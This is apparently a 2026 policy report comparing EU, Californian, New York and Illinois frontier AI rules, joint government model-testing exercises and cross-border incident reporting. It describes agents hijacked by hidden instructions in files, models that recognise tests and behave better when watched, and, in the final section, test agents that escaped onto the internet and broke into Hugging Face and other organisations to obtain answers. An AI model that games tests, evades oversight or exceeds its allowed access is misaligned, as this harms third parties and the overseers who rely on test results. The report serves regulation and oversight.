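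New York soon followed California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments she had negotiated, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the act with California's text. They also removed a test based on the cost of training a model. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* puts that threshold at $100 million in computing costs.

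Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Its law is the first in the country to require independent audits of frontier developers, once a year from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Which developers the rules cover

The EU's rules have the lowest computing threshold of the three. The safety chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is for developers of models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that models above 10²⁵ computing operations carry this risk, whatever the company's revenue. California and New York start at 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher.

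The two states also count computing that a developer adds after the original training. If a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later uses another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁶ exceeds the threshold.

Most of the state duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with $300 million in revenue and a model above the threshold only has to publish basic facts when it releases the model, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. In both states, the civil penalties for breaking the publication and reporting rules apply only to large developers, so the start-up would not face them if it failed to publish these facts.

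### What the three texts require

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the EU's expectations in far more detail than either state does for its own. The New York column below follows the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | EU Code | California | New York |
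|---|---|---|---|
| For the public | Summaries of the framework and of reports on models, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The framework, and a report on each new model | The same, with a framework that goes into "detail" |
| For the regulator only | Unredacted framework and full report on each model | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts |
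| Outside evaluation | Expected, unless the developer can justify an exception | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used outsiders | As in California |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, listed as one sign of a healthy risk culture | Legal protection for safety staff and an anonymous reporting channel | No provisions in this act |
| Maximum penalty | None under the Code itself; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
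| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

California and New York have converged on enforceable rules that impose nearly the same duties on the same companies, with similar penalties. The EU differs most in who receives the information. Its regulator, the AI Office, gets full evaluation results, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, but the public may get only a summary. In the two states, the public sees the framework itself. A company may black out trade secrets or security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

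Only the EU kept the promise to hold back a dangerous model. Signatories to the Code proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and they must define measurable risk levels in advance. California and New York only require a company to describe how it reviews risks when it decides on a release, and neither state sets a limit of its own.

However, both states require a large developer to comply with the framework it has published. If a company writes that it will not release a model above a certain level of danger and then releases one, the state's attorney general can sue. This makes promises like those made in Seoul enforceable, but only if a company chooses to make them.

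This may encourage companies to promise less. A company that writes "we will consider additional safeguards" can hardly violate that commitment. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. New York's requirement for detail partly addresses this problem. The state's Department of Financial Services, which will house a new office for the act, can also adopt rules and consider further reporting requirements. California's law gives state agencies no comparable general power.

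Supporters see the lack of fixed limits as an advantage. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That speed is a good reason not to write today's test scores into a statute, but a weaker objection to the European approach, in which companies set and update the limits and a regulator can challenge them.

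California's law gives whistleblowers more protection than the other two texts do. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Other employees, such as an engineer who works on a chatbot's design and notices a danger, may have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law. The EU's general whistleblower directive applies alongside the Code.

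### One framework for three regulators

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It plans to release the model in Europe, California and New York on 1 March 2027, when all three sets of rules will apply, and wants one framework to cover all three. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows that this is feasible. METR wrote it for a hypothetical developer, drawing mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies.

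The company would do best to start from the EU text, because it is the most demanding, and then add what the states require:

| Subject | Shared text | To add for the EU | To add for California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control | Harmful manipulation of people | The states' definition of catastrophe: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
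| Thresholds | Capabilities that trigger safeguards | At least one measurable level the model has not reached, a safety margin, and a forecast of when a model will pass the highest level reached so far | Nothing |
| Release decision | Who reviews the tests and safeguards | A rule to proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Review before extensive internal use |
| Outside evaluators | When the company uses them and for what | Free access for independent evaluators after release | Nothing |
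| Security | Protection of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | The kinds of attacker the company must be able to resist | Nothing |
| Standards | Technical standards the company follows | Nothing | How the framework incorporates national and international standards |
| Internal use | Risks from models the company uses itself | Nothing | How it manages a model that gets around human oversight |
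| Updates | Yearly review | Version number and list of changes | Publication of major changes, with reasons, within 30 days |

Most of the document can therefore serve all three regulators. The EU requirements take the most work, and the state additions are fairly short. A framework written only for California would be a poor starting point for Europe, because California lists ten subjects to cover but lets the company decide nearly all of what to say about them.

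The company would have to approve the framework internally at least two weeks before release, so by 15 February, or sooner if an earlier EU deadline applies. It would then have five business days to send the AI Office an unredacted copy. California and New York require the company to publish the framework on its website, but it can remove sensitive passages from that version.

If a company uses one text for all three jurisdictions and publishes its EU commitments worldwide as part of its framework on catastrophic risk, California and New York could penalise it for breaking them. For instance, it might promise European regulators free access for outside evaluators and then refuse it. California does not require such access, but its attorney general could argue that the company had failed to comply with its own framework. A cautious lawyer would probably put the purely European commitments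 in a separate annex.

The rest of the paperwork is harder to combine. The AI Office requires a full report on the model, normally by the release date. California and New York require a shorter public report at or before release, and regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. In California, the company must also tell its safety staff about their rights, run the anonymous channel and give whistleblowers monthly updates. In New York, it must file a disclosure statement before it operates the model there, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the new office's running costs. The deadlines for reporting accidents also differ.

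The shared document saves the company time, but it falls short of mutual recognition because each regulator would still judge the framework for itself. The AI Office, for example, could find the company's thresholds too lax even if neither state objected.

The penalties would be just as uneven. For a company with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be about $60 million, while a first violation in California or New York would cost at most $1 million, or 0.05 percent of revenue. Damage to the company's reputation might matter more.

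### What signing the EU Code achieves

The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their binding duties under Article 55 of the AI Act. The article requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The EU and its member states have confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty. Signatories also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently.

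The same page lists 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta announced that it would not sign (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025), and the major Chinese developers have not signed either (encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that have not signed have the same legal duties as signatories if they offer their models in the EU, but must prove compliance another way.

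Signing the Code does not fulfil a company's duties under Article 55, since the company might sign and then ignore its own framework. Even following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, as Samwald and colleagues write in its opening objectives. If a signatory ran all the expected tests but used methods too weak to detect that its model could break into power stations, the AI Office could still find that the company had failed to assess a systemic risk. Meta could also meet every duty without signing the Code.

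Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to act on such findings through the AI Office, and its powers include recalling a model and imposing fines. Before that, providers had a year's grace to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The powers apply first to newer models; for models already on the market when the duties began, the rules become enforceable in 2027, according to *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* from SCL, a British society for technology law.

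### Will companies follow EU rules everywhere?

The Code would matter far more if companies applied it in every market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the Code's safety chapter might indicate which practices will shape expectations worldwide. Others doubt this, and the disagreement is about how easily a company can treat Europe differently from other markets.

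*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises both positions. Christoph argues that a developer can sell one model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, and contrasts this with data protection. To comply with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, companies rebuilt the systems that store data and record consent, after which running a weaker parallel system elsewhere made no economic sense. Christoph argues that AI developers face no such pressure, except perhaps with frontier models. Even there, Christoph thinks the EU would have to specify any changes to the model early enough to influence developers.

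Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the Code already works this way. On this view, its safety measures all apply to the model, not to the products that companies build with it, and signatories will follow the Code everywhere because customising a model for each market would be expensive.

Both arguments fit parts of the Code. Security best supports Iradukunda's. A thief who copies the weights from a server in Texas has the same model that Europeans use, so a company can hardly protect it for Europe alone. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data, or training the model to refuse certain requests, is also hard to do for Europe alone. But the Code also suggests filters on what users type and limits on who gets access, and a company can vary both by country. The detailed reports go only to the AI Office. A company can also delay a model's release in Europe or never offer it there.

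The Code is therefore more likely to spread safeguards, mostly among its signatories, than to spread information. The state laws may spread information more than safeguards. For example, an official in Nairobi can read the framework that a developer publishes for California, but cannot demand the report that the same developer gives the AI Office.

Within the United States, the case for a common baseline is stronger because the state laws are so similar. The Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have set a national standard in practice. That standard may not be secure, since KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge some state AI laws under Executive Order 14365.

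### The federal bills

Congress has moved from overriding the states towards adding to their rules. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft borrowed many of the states' definitions but exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it displaced so many state laws.

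In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports it, the bill would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models, but would generally have left states free to regulate how people use AI. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

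*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals that were before Congress by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What happens before release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The model must meet government safety standards |
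| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government must approve the model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Unlike the EU Code and the three state laws, the SAFE AI Act would have the government decide what counts as safe enough. The Act would also let the federal testing centre, CAISI, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, and it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

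The White House is also moving away from purely voluntary measures. Its June executive order ruled out mandatory licensing, but Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

Any of these bills would add a federal regulator for developers without removing the state ones. It would also give other governments a national counterpart with legal powers over American developers, which the United States now lacks. Passage is uncertain, since only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and it has just one. That bill's emergency powers for the Commerce Secretary to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even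 if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028, six months after the audit duty begins in Illinois.

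## Joint safety tests by government AI institutes

A company that promises to hold back a model that reaches a certain level of danger has to measure that danger. If two governments measure it differently, the same model can exceed that level in one country but not in the other. Since 2024, government testing bodies from ten jurisdictions have compared their methods to find out how large such differences are and what causes them.

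### The network and its exercises

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) describes them as "technical organisations". In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The UK became its coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members now concentrate on the science of measurement, which governments and businesses also need when they decide whether to use an AI system.

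The network has no power over developers, so it cannot demand a model, order a change or stop a release. The EU's AI Office gets its powers from the AI Act, not from the network.

The members have run three joint exercises, the last of them in two parts:

| | First | Second | Third: fraud and data leaks | Third: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October and November 2024 | February 2025 | Published July 2025 | Published July 2025 |
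| Who ran the tests | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | UK, EU and Australia |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models | Two unnamed open models |
| Tasks | Maths, reading and multilingual questions | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language | 119 hacking puzzles |
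| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | 10 | 9 | Not compared |
| Held constant | The model and the questions | Settings, AI grader and guide for human reviewers | Tasks, simulated tools, AI graders and guide for reviewers | Ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the same tools |

Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK also took part in the second exercise, mostly by translating prompts and judging answers. The United States is not listed as a participant in any exercise after the first, although the hacking tests used software its institute wrote.

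### One model, three scores

The first exercise compared the testers more than it tested the model. The three institutes deliberately used old public tests, and leading models had probably already mastered at least two of them. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 89.9 percent and the American score was 96.4 percent, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

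The teams shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the limit on answer length and to the way their software extracted the final number from the text. If a model reaches the limit halfway through its reasoning, for example, it never gives an answer and the software marks it wrong. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. Faults in the test had therefore accounted for about 63 wrong answers in every 1,000 questions.

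On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 in the UK's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the United States'. This time the differences came from prompting rather than mistakes. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, the Singaporean team added four examples, and the American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompt. Debugging cannot remove such differences, so testers have to decide whether to measure what a model does for an ordinary user or what it can do for a skilled one.

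### Ten languages

The second exercise tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in Telugu or Kiswahili. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. An AI model graded the answers, and then people who knew each language judged them too.

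In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that human reviewers found an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 percent of the other's. Other languages generally did slightly worse than English, though several did better on privacy. Safeguards against jailbreaks were the weakest. Most results come from a single run with few reviewers, so small gaps between languages are weak evidence of real differences.

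The AI grader disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 percent in Japanese and 15.0 percent in Telugu. Most often, the model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the grader passed the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would work for a DNA test. The grader accepted the model's answer, which explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice, but the human reviewer rejected it.

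Errors of this size can change a conclusion. Suppose humans would accept 75 percent of a model's answers in Japanese. If the grader disagreed with them on 18.9 percent of all answers, and every disagreement came from the grader being too lenient, the model would score about 94 percent.

Translation also changed which answers were correct. Canada's reviewers, who judged the Cantonese answers, noticed that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016. A prompt that depends on local law needs a different answer key in each country, even when the test method is the same.

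### Agents

AI agents are harder to test because they take actions as well as produce text. In the first part of the third exercise, agents worked with simulated tools such as email and banking software. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 percent for the larger model and 23 percent for the smaller one. A failure did not always mean harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not work the tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks failed for practical reasons of this kind. The pass rate therefore combines harmful behaviour with incompetence, and a regulator would need separate figures for each.

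The AI graders did worse than before. On average they disagreed with humans on about 23 and 28 percent of tasks, according to the AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, and in most languages they were too lenient. The humans sometimes disagreed with each other too, for instance on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

In the hacking tests, the testers changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt made no significant difference. Removing one of the agent's tools did not either, because the agents usually worked around its absence. Doubling the token limit barely helped. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, clearly hurt one model but not the other. These results are somewhat reassuring, but they conflict with the first exercise, where prompts mattered a great deal. Testers probably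 cannot know in advance which choices will matter for a given model, so they have to try several.

Some of the test material was faulty too. One puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40 percent of one model's failures and 13 percent of the other's. More capable models would probably have worked around many of these faults, so the scores may be too low.

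Singapore and South Korea have since continued testing as a pair. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested whether agents expose sensitive data during routine work, with no attacker involved.

### How small choices change a score

The number of attempts may matter most. In the easier of the two hacking tests, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not on others. Its score would be 57 percentage points higher if one success in ten attempts counted as solving a task than if all ten had to succeed.

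A hypothetical example shows the combined effect of such choices. An agent makes ten attempts at each of 100 hacking tasks. It solves 30 tasks on every attempt, 40 on three of the ten, and 30 on none.

| What the tester does | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Averages all attempts | 30 + (40 × 0.3) | 42 |
| Counts a task if any attempt succeeds | 30 + 40 | 70 |
| Counts a task only if every attempt succeeds | 30 | 30 |
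| Averages, with a better prompt that lifts the middle group to five successes in ten | 30 + (40 × 0.5) | 50 |
| Averages, but leaves out a tool that ten of the reliable tasks need | 20 + (40 × 0.3) | 32 |
| Averages, with an AI grader that accepts a tenth of the failures | 42 + (58 × 0.1) | 48 |

If a law required extra safeguards for any agent that scores 50 or more, this same agent would need them under only two of the six prompting methods.

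All three ways of counting are valid. A criminal can try ten times and needs only one success, so 70 is the best guide to misuse. A company that wants the agent to check the company's defences every night cares more about the 30. The institutes therefore have to agree on what a test is for before they can agree on a common method.

### What the members agree on

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of consensus that the members published in February 2026. Most are general, such as having a clear objective, reporting methods openly and considering different languages and cultures.

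Their first detailed guidance followed in July, at a meeting in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run ready-made tests with automatic grading. It builds largely on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, so American methods remain influential even though the United States sat out two exercises. Several of its recommendations address problems from the joint tests:

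- Grade every model's answers in the same way. Prompts may differ if the aim is to find out the best each model can do.
- Adjust prompts on one set of questions and report the results from another. As a starting point, 70 to 80 percent of the questions can go into the first set.
- Run each question several times and report the uncertainty.
- Check a sample of the AI grader's decisions against human ones.
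- Keep the full logs, with the model version, the company that hosted it and all the settings.
- Read the transcripts for signs of cheating, such as a model that looks up the answers online.

An evaluator who followed this guidance would have caught most of the errors in the first exercise. But the guidance leaves out the tests that matter most for severe risks: tests of agents, red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps a human user, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The members plan to work on agents next.

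The recommendations also don't cover how to interpret results, so there is no agreed pass mark. Two institutes could follow every recommendation, get the same result, and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release. Most national rules on testing have the same gap.

### How governments get access to models

Most models in the joint exercises were open, so anybody can download and test them without permission. The most capable models are usually closed, and a government that wants to test one before release mostly depends on the developer's consent.

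In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The tests focus on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI had such agreements before June 2026, according to an industry executive quoted in CPO Magazine.

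Executive Order 14409, signed that month, adds a second voluntary route for models with advanced hacking abilities. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design it. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and the developer and the government can choose those partners together. Operators of power grids or hospitals could then repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool.

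The order includes a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, uses classified tests to decide which models are covered. Crossing the threshold only qualifies a model for the early access and does not mean it has failed a test. Other governments cannot adopt the threshold unless the US government shares it with them.

Under both arrangements, developers choose whether to submit a model for testing, the government receives the result in confidence, and a bad result has no set consequence. Developers have reasons to cooperate, since they get free expertise and may avoid stricter laws, but a company that expects an embarrassing result can decline.

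### China and models that recognise tests

China is not a member of the network. Any institute can download and test China's open models, but the network has no Chinese institute that has agreed to the method and would accept the results. China's absence affects even the language tests, since the Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada.

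Every tester also faces the problem that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a good score may be a poor guide to its behaviour after release. In the third exercise, a few agents remarked that their surroundings were simulated, and some of them carried out the harmful task while warning against doing so in the real world. The network asks evaluators in its guidance to report such remarks, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to measure that. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, and test recognition adds to the difficulty.

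More realistic tests would help, but they also carry risks. The UK institute paused its most dangerous hacking tests after an incident, disclosed in August 2026, in which agents with real internet access acted against real people (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### A shared method without a shared threshold

Countries could test AI models in much the same way while setting different limits, as they do for alcohol in drivers' blood. After joint debugging, the three institutes' maths scores were within 1.6 points of each other, without the institutes having to agree on how good at maths a model should be.

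The institutes found their errors by exchanging code, logs and transcripts, which was easy with an open model and harmless questions. It will be harder with the tests that matter most. Confidentiality terms may prevent such an exchange when the model is unreleased, and no one would want to circulate a list of questions about nerve agents. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a post in which Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold material of that kind.

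Two institutes could get around this by first comparing their methods on an open model. If their scores matched, each would have some reason to trust the other's results on a closed model without seeing the logs. This would give a regulator a basis for accepting a foreign result, though it would still fall well short of mutual recognition.

Joint tests could let a small ministry understand the scores in another country's test report without hiring its own testers. Developers might have to run fewer versions of the same test, and would find it harder to pick the version with the most flattering result. When two regulators reached different decisions, they would know the cause was a disagreement about acceptable risk, not a difference in testing software.

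None of this would stop a dangerous model, because nobody has to act on a test score. France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. A government could do this publicly, without other countries' agreement, by announcing before a test which score would lead it to ask the developer for stronger safeguards.

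## Reporting serious AI incidents across borders

Even good tests miss some dangers, so governments also need to hear quickly when an AI system has harmed someone. A report in one country can warn regulators elsewhere, because the same model usually serves customers in many countries. But when AI agents under test broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026, California's reporting duty did not apply, and lawyers dispute whether the EU's law covers such tests.

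### Four parts of a working duty

A reporting duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence. Suppose a bank must report serious failures of its AI to its supervisor "promptly" or pay a fine. Because "promptly" sets no end date, the bank can always say that a report is on its way. If the rule sets a 72-hour limit but no fine, the bank faces no penalty for reporting late. If it sets both but does not define a serious failure, the bank decides for itself whether the 72 hours have begun. If the rule names no recipient, even a willing bank does not know where to send its report.

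*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* lists only three incident-reporting provisions that state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, and a provision added by the Digital Omnibus requires certain providers to report directly to the AI Office. The third is a Brazilian rule that gives courts 72 hours to report harmful events involving generative AI, backed by corrective orders. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and none outside the EU requires the company that built a model to report incidents.

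Some governments reuse older reporting channels instead. Two Indian guidelines route AI incident reports through the national cybersecurity agency, with a six-hour deadline. Voluntary guidance from South Korea's financial supervisor calls for an immediate report if an AI incident that could spread through the financial system has occurred or may occur. Older channels send reports to a regulator with powers over the firm, but the events that trigger a report stay the same, so an AI failure that causes no data breach, outage or suspicious payment may go unreported.

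### The OECD's common form

The OECD has tried to standardise what a report contains. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out 29 criteria, which they selected from 88 in four existing resources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. The criteria fall roughly into four groups:

| Group | Criteria | Mandatory |
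|---|---|---|
| What happened (10) | Title, description, the AI's role, date, country, supporting material, misuse, industry, business function, critical infrastructure | Title, description, the AI's role, supporting material |
| Which system (9) | Name and version, developer or deployer, breadth of use, training data, model, usage rights, interaction with other AI, task, autonomy | None |
| Who was harmed, and how (6) | Severity, type of harm, amount of harm, people affected, human rights, AI principles concerned | Severity, type of harm |
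| What was done, and who reports it (4) | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident, further information, the submitter's details | The submitter's details |

A report can therefore be complete without naming the product, its developer, the date or the country. That suits members of the public who know only some of the details, but a regulator could not use such a report to find other users of the same system. National authorities can make more of the fields mandatory.

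The OECD's reporting framework covers near misses as well as harm. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that has led to harm and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. The severity scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster". The framework has no deadline or penalty, so it can standardise reports required under other rules but cannot compel anyone to report.

### What the EU, California and New York require

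| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of the system | Provider of the model | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident; the Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
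| Recipient | National authority, or the AI Office for certain providers | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code gives developers two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the rest. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to Future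 of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The first report must cover the chain of events and the model's part in it.

California's SB 53 also has four categories of incident. Three apply only if harm occurs: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk (over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition of an incident, but the final version adopts California's (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

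Few people will see these reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and its emergency office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information once a year. A warning of imminent danger goes to whichever authority can act on it, such as the police. In the EU, reports go to different bodies, none of which has a mandate to combine or publish them, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). As a result, two authorities could each hold part of the evidence about the same faulty model without knowing it.

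### Why the harm categories do not match

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compared the EU and Californian triggers and found that both would miss incidents. The EU's categories are broad but hard to apply. To recognise a breach of fundamental rights law, a developer would have to identify every relevant obligation and work out what a breach of each looks like in its own data. California's numerical thresholds are easy to apply but exclude serious incidents that fall well below them. For example, an attack that exposed 10,000 people and caused documented psychological harm would fall far short of both 50 casualties and $1 billion.

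Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms use intermediate thresholds for computer failures, such as 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or over €100,000 in losses. Similar thresholds for AI incidents would cover many events that California's definition misses, and a company could check them within hours.

Gomez and colleagues tested their own reporting criteria on ten incidents. Five called for international coordination, two for an alert and three for no international response. The sample is small, and the researchers made the judgements themselves. The gaps they found in the two laws are better supported, because anyone can check them against the legal texts.

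Near misses are a gap in the reporting rules. California requires developers to report stolen model weights only once a person is hurt, which may happen on another continent where the developer cannot see it. But in public health, governments must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues want a similar rule for stolen weights, AI help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The EU Code partly does this by including the theft of weights in its five-day category. Under the Code, companies are expected to report other near misses only if they judge that these undermine their case for the model's safety. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses anywhere in their sample.

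Harms that build up from many small events are also hard to report. At its peak, the image generator in xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might count as a moderate incident, but neither law requires a company to count them together. DORA, by contrast, requires financial firms to combine incidents with the same root cause.

Some harms are not tied to a single event. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A duty to report each case would overwhelm any regulator. Gomez and colleagues propose that companies track such figures continuously and report an abnormal rise, much as banks monitor losses from fraud. But developers do not yet define these harms the same way, so a rise reported by one company would be hard to compare with another company's figures.

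### Agents that acted outside their tests

Three disclosures in the summer of 2026 tested these rules. In the first, OpenAI (2026) reported that models in an internal hacking test had found a way onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to obtain the answers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests.

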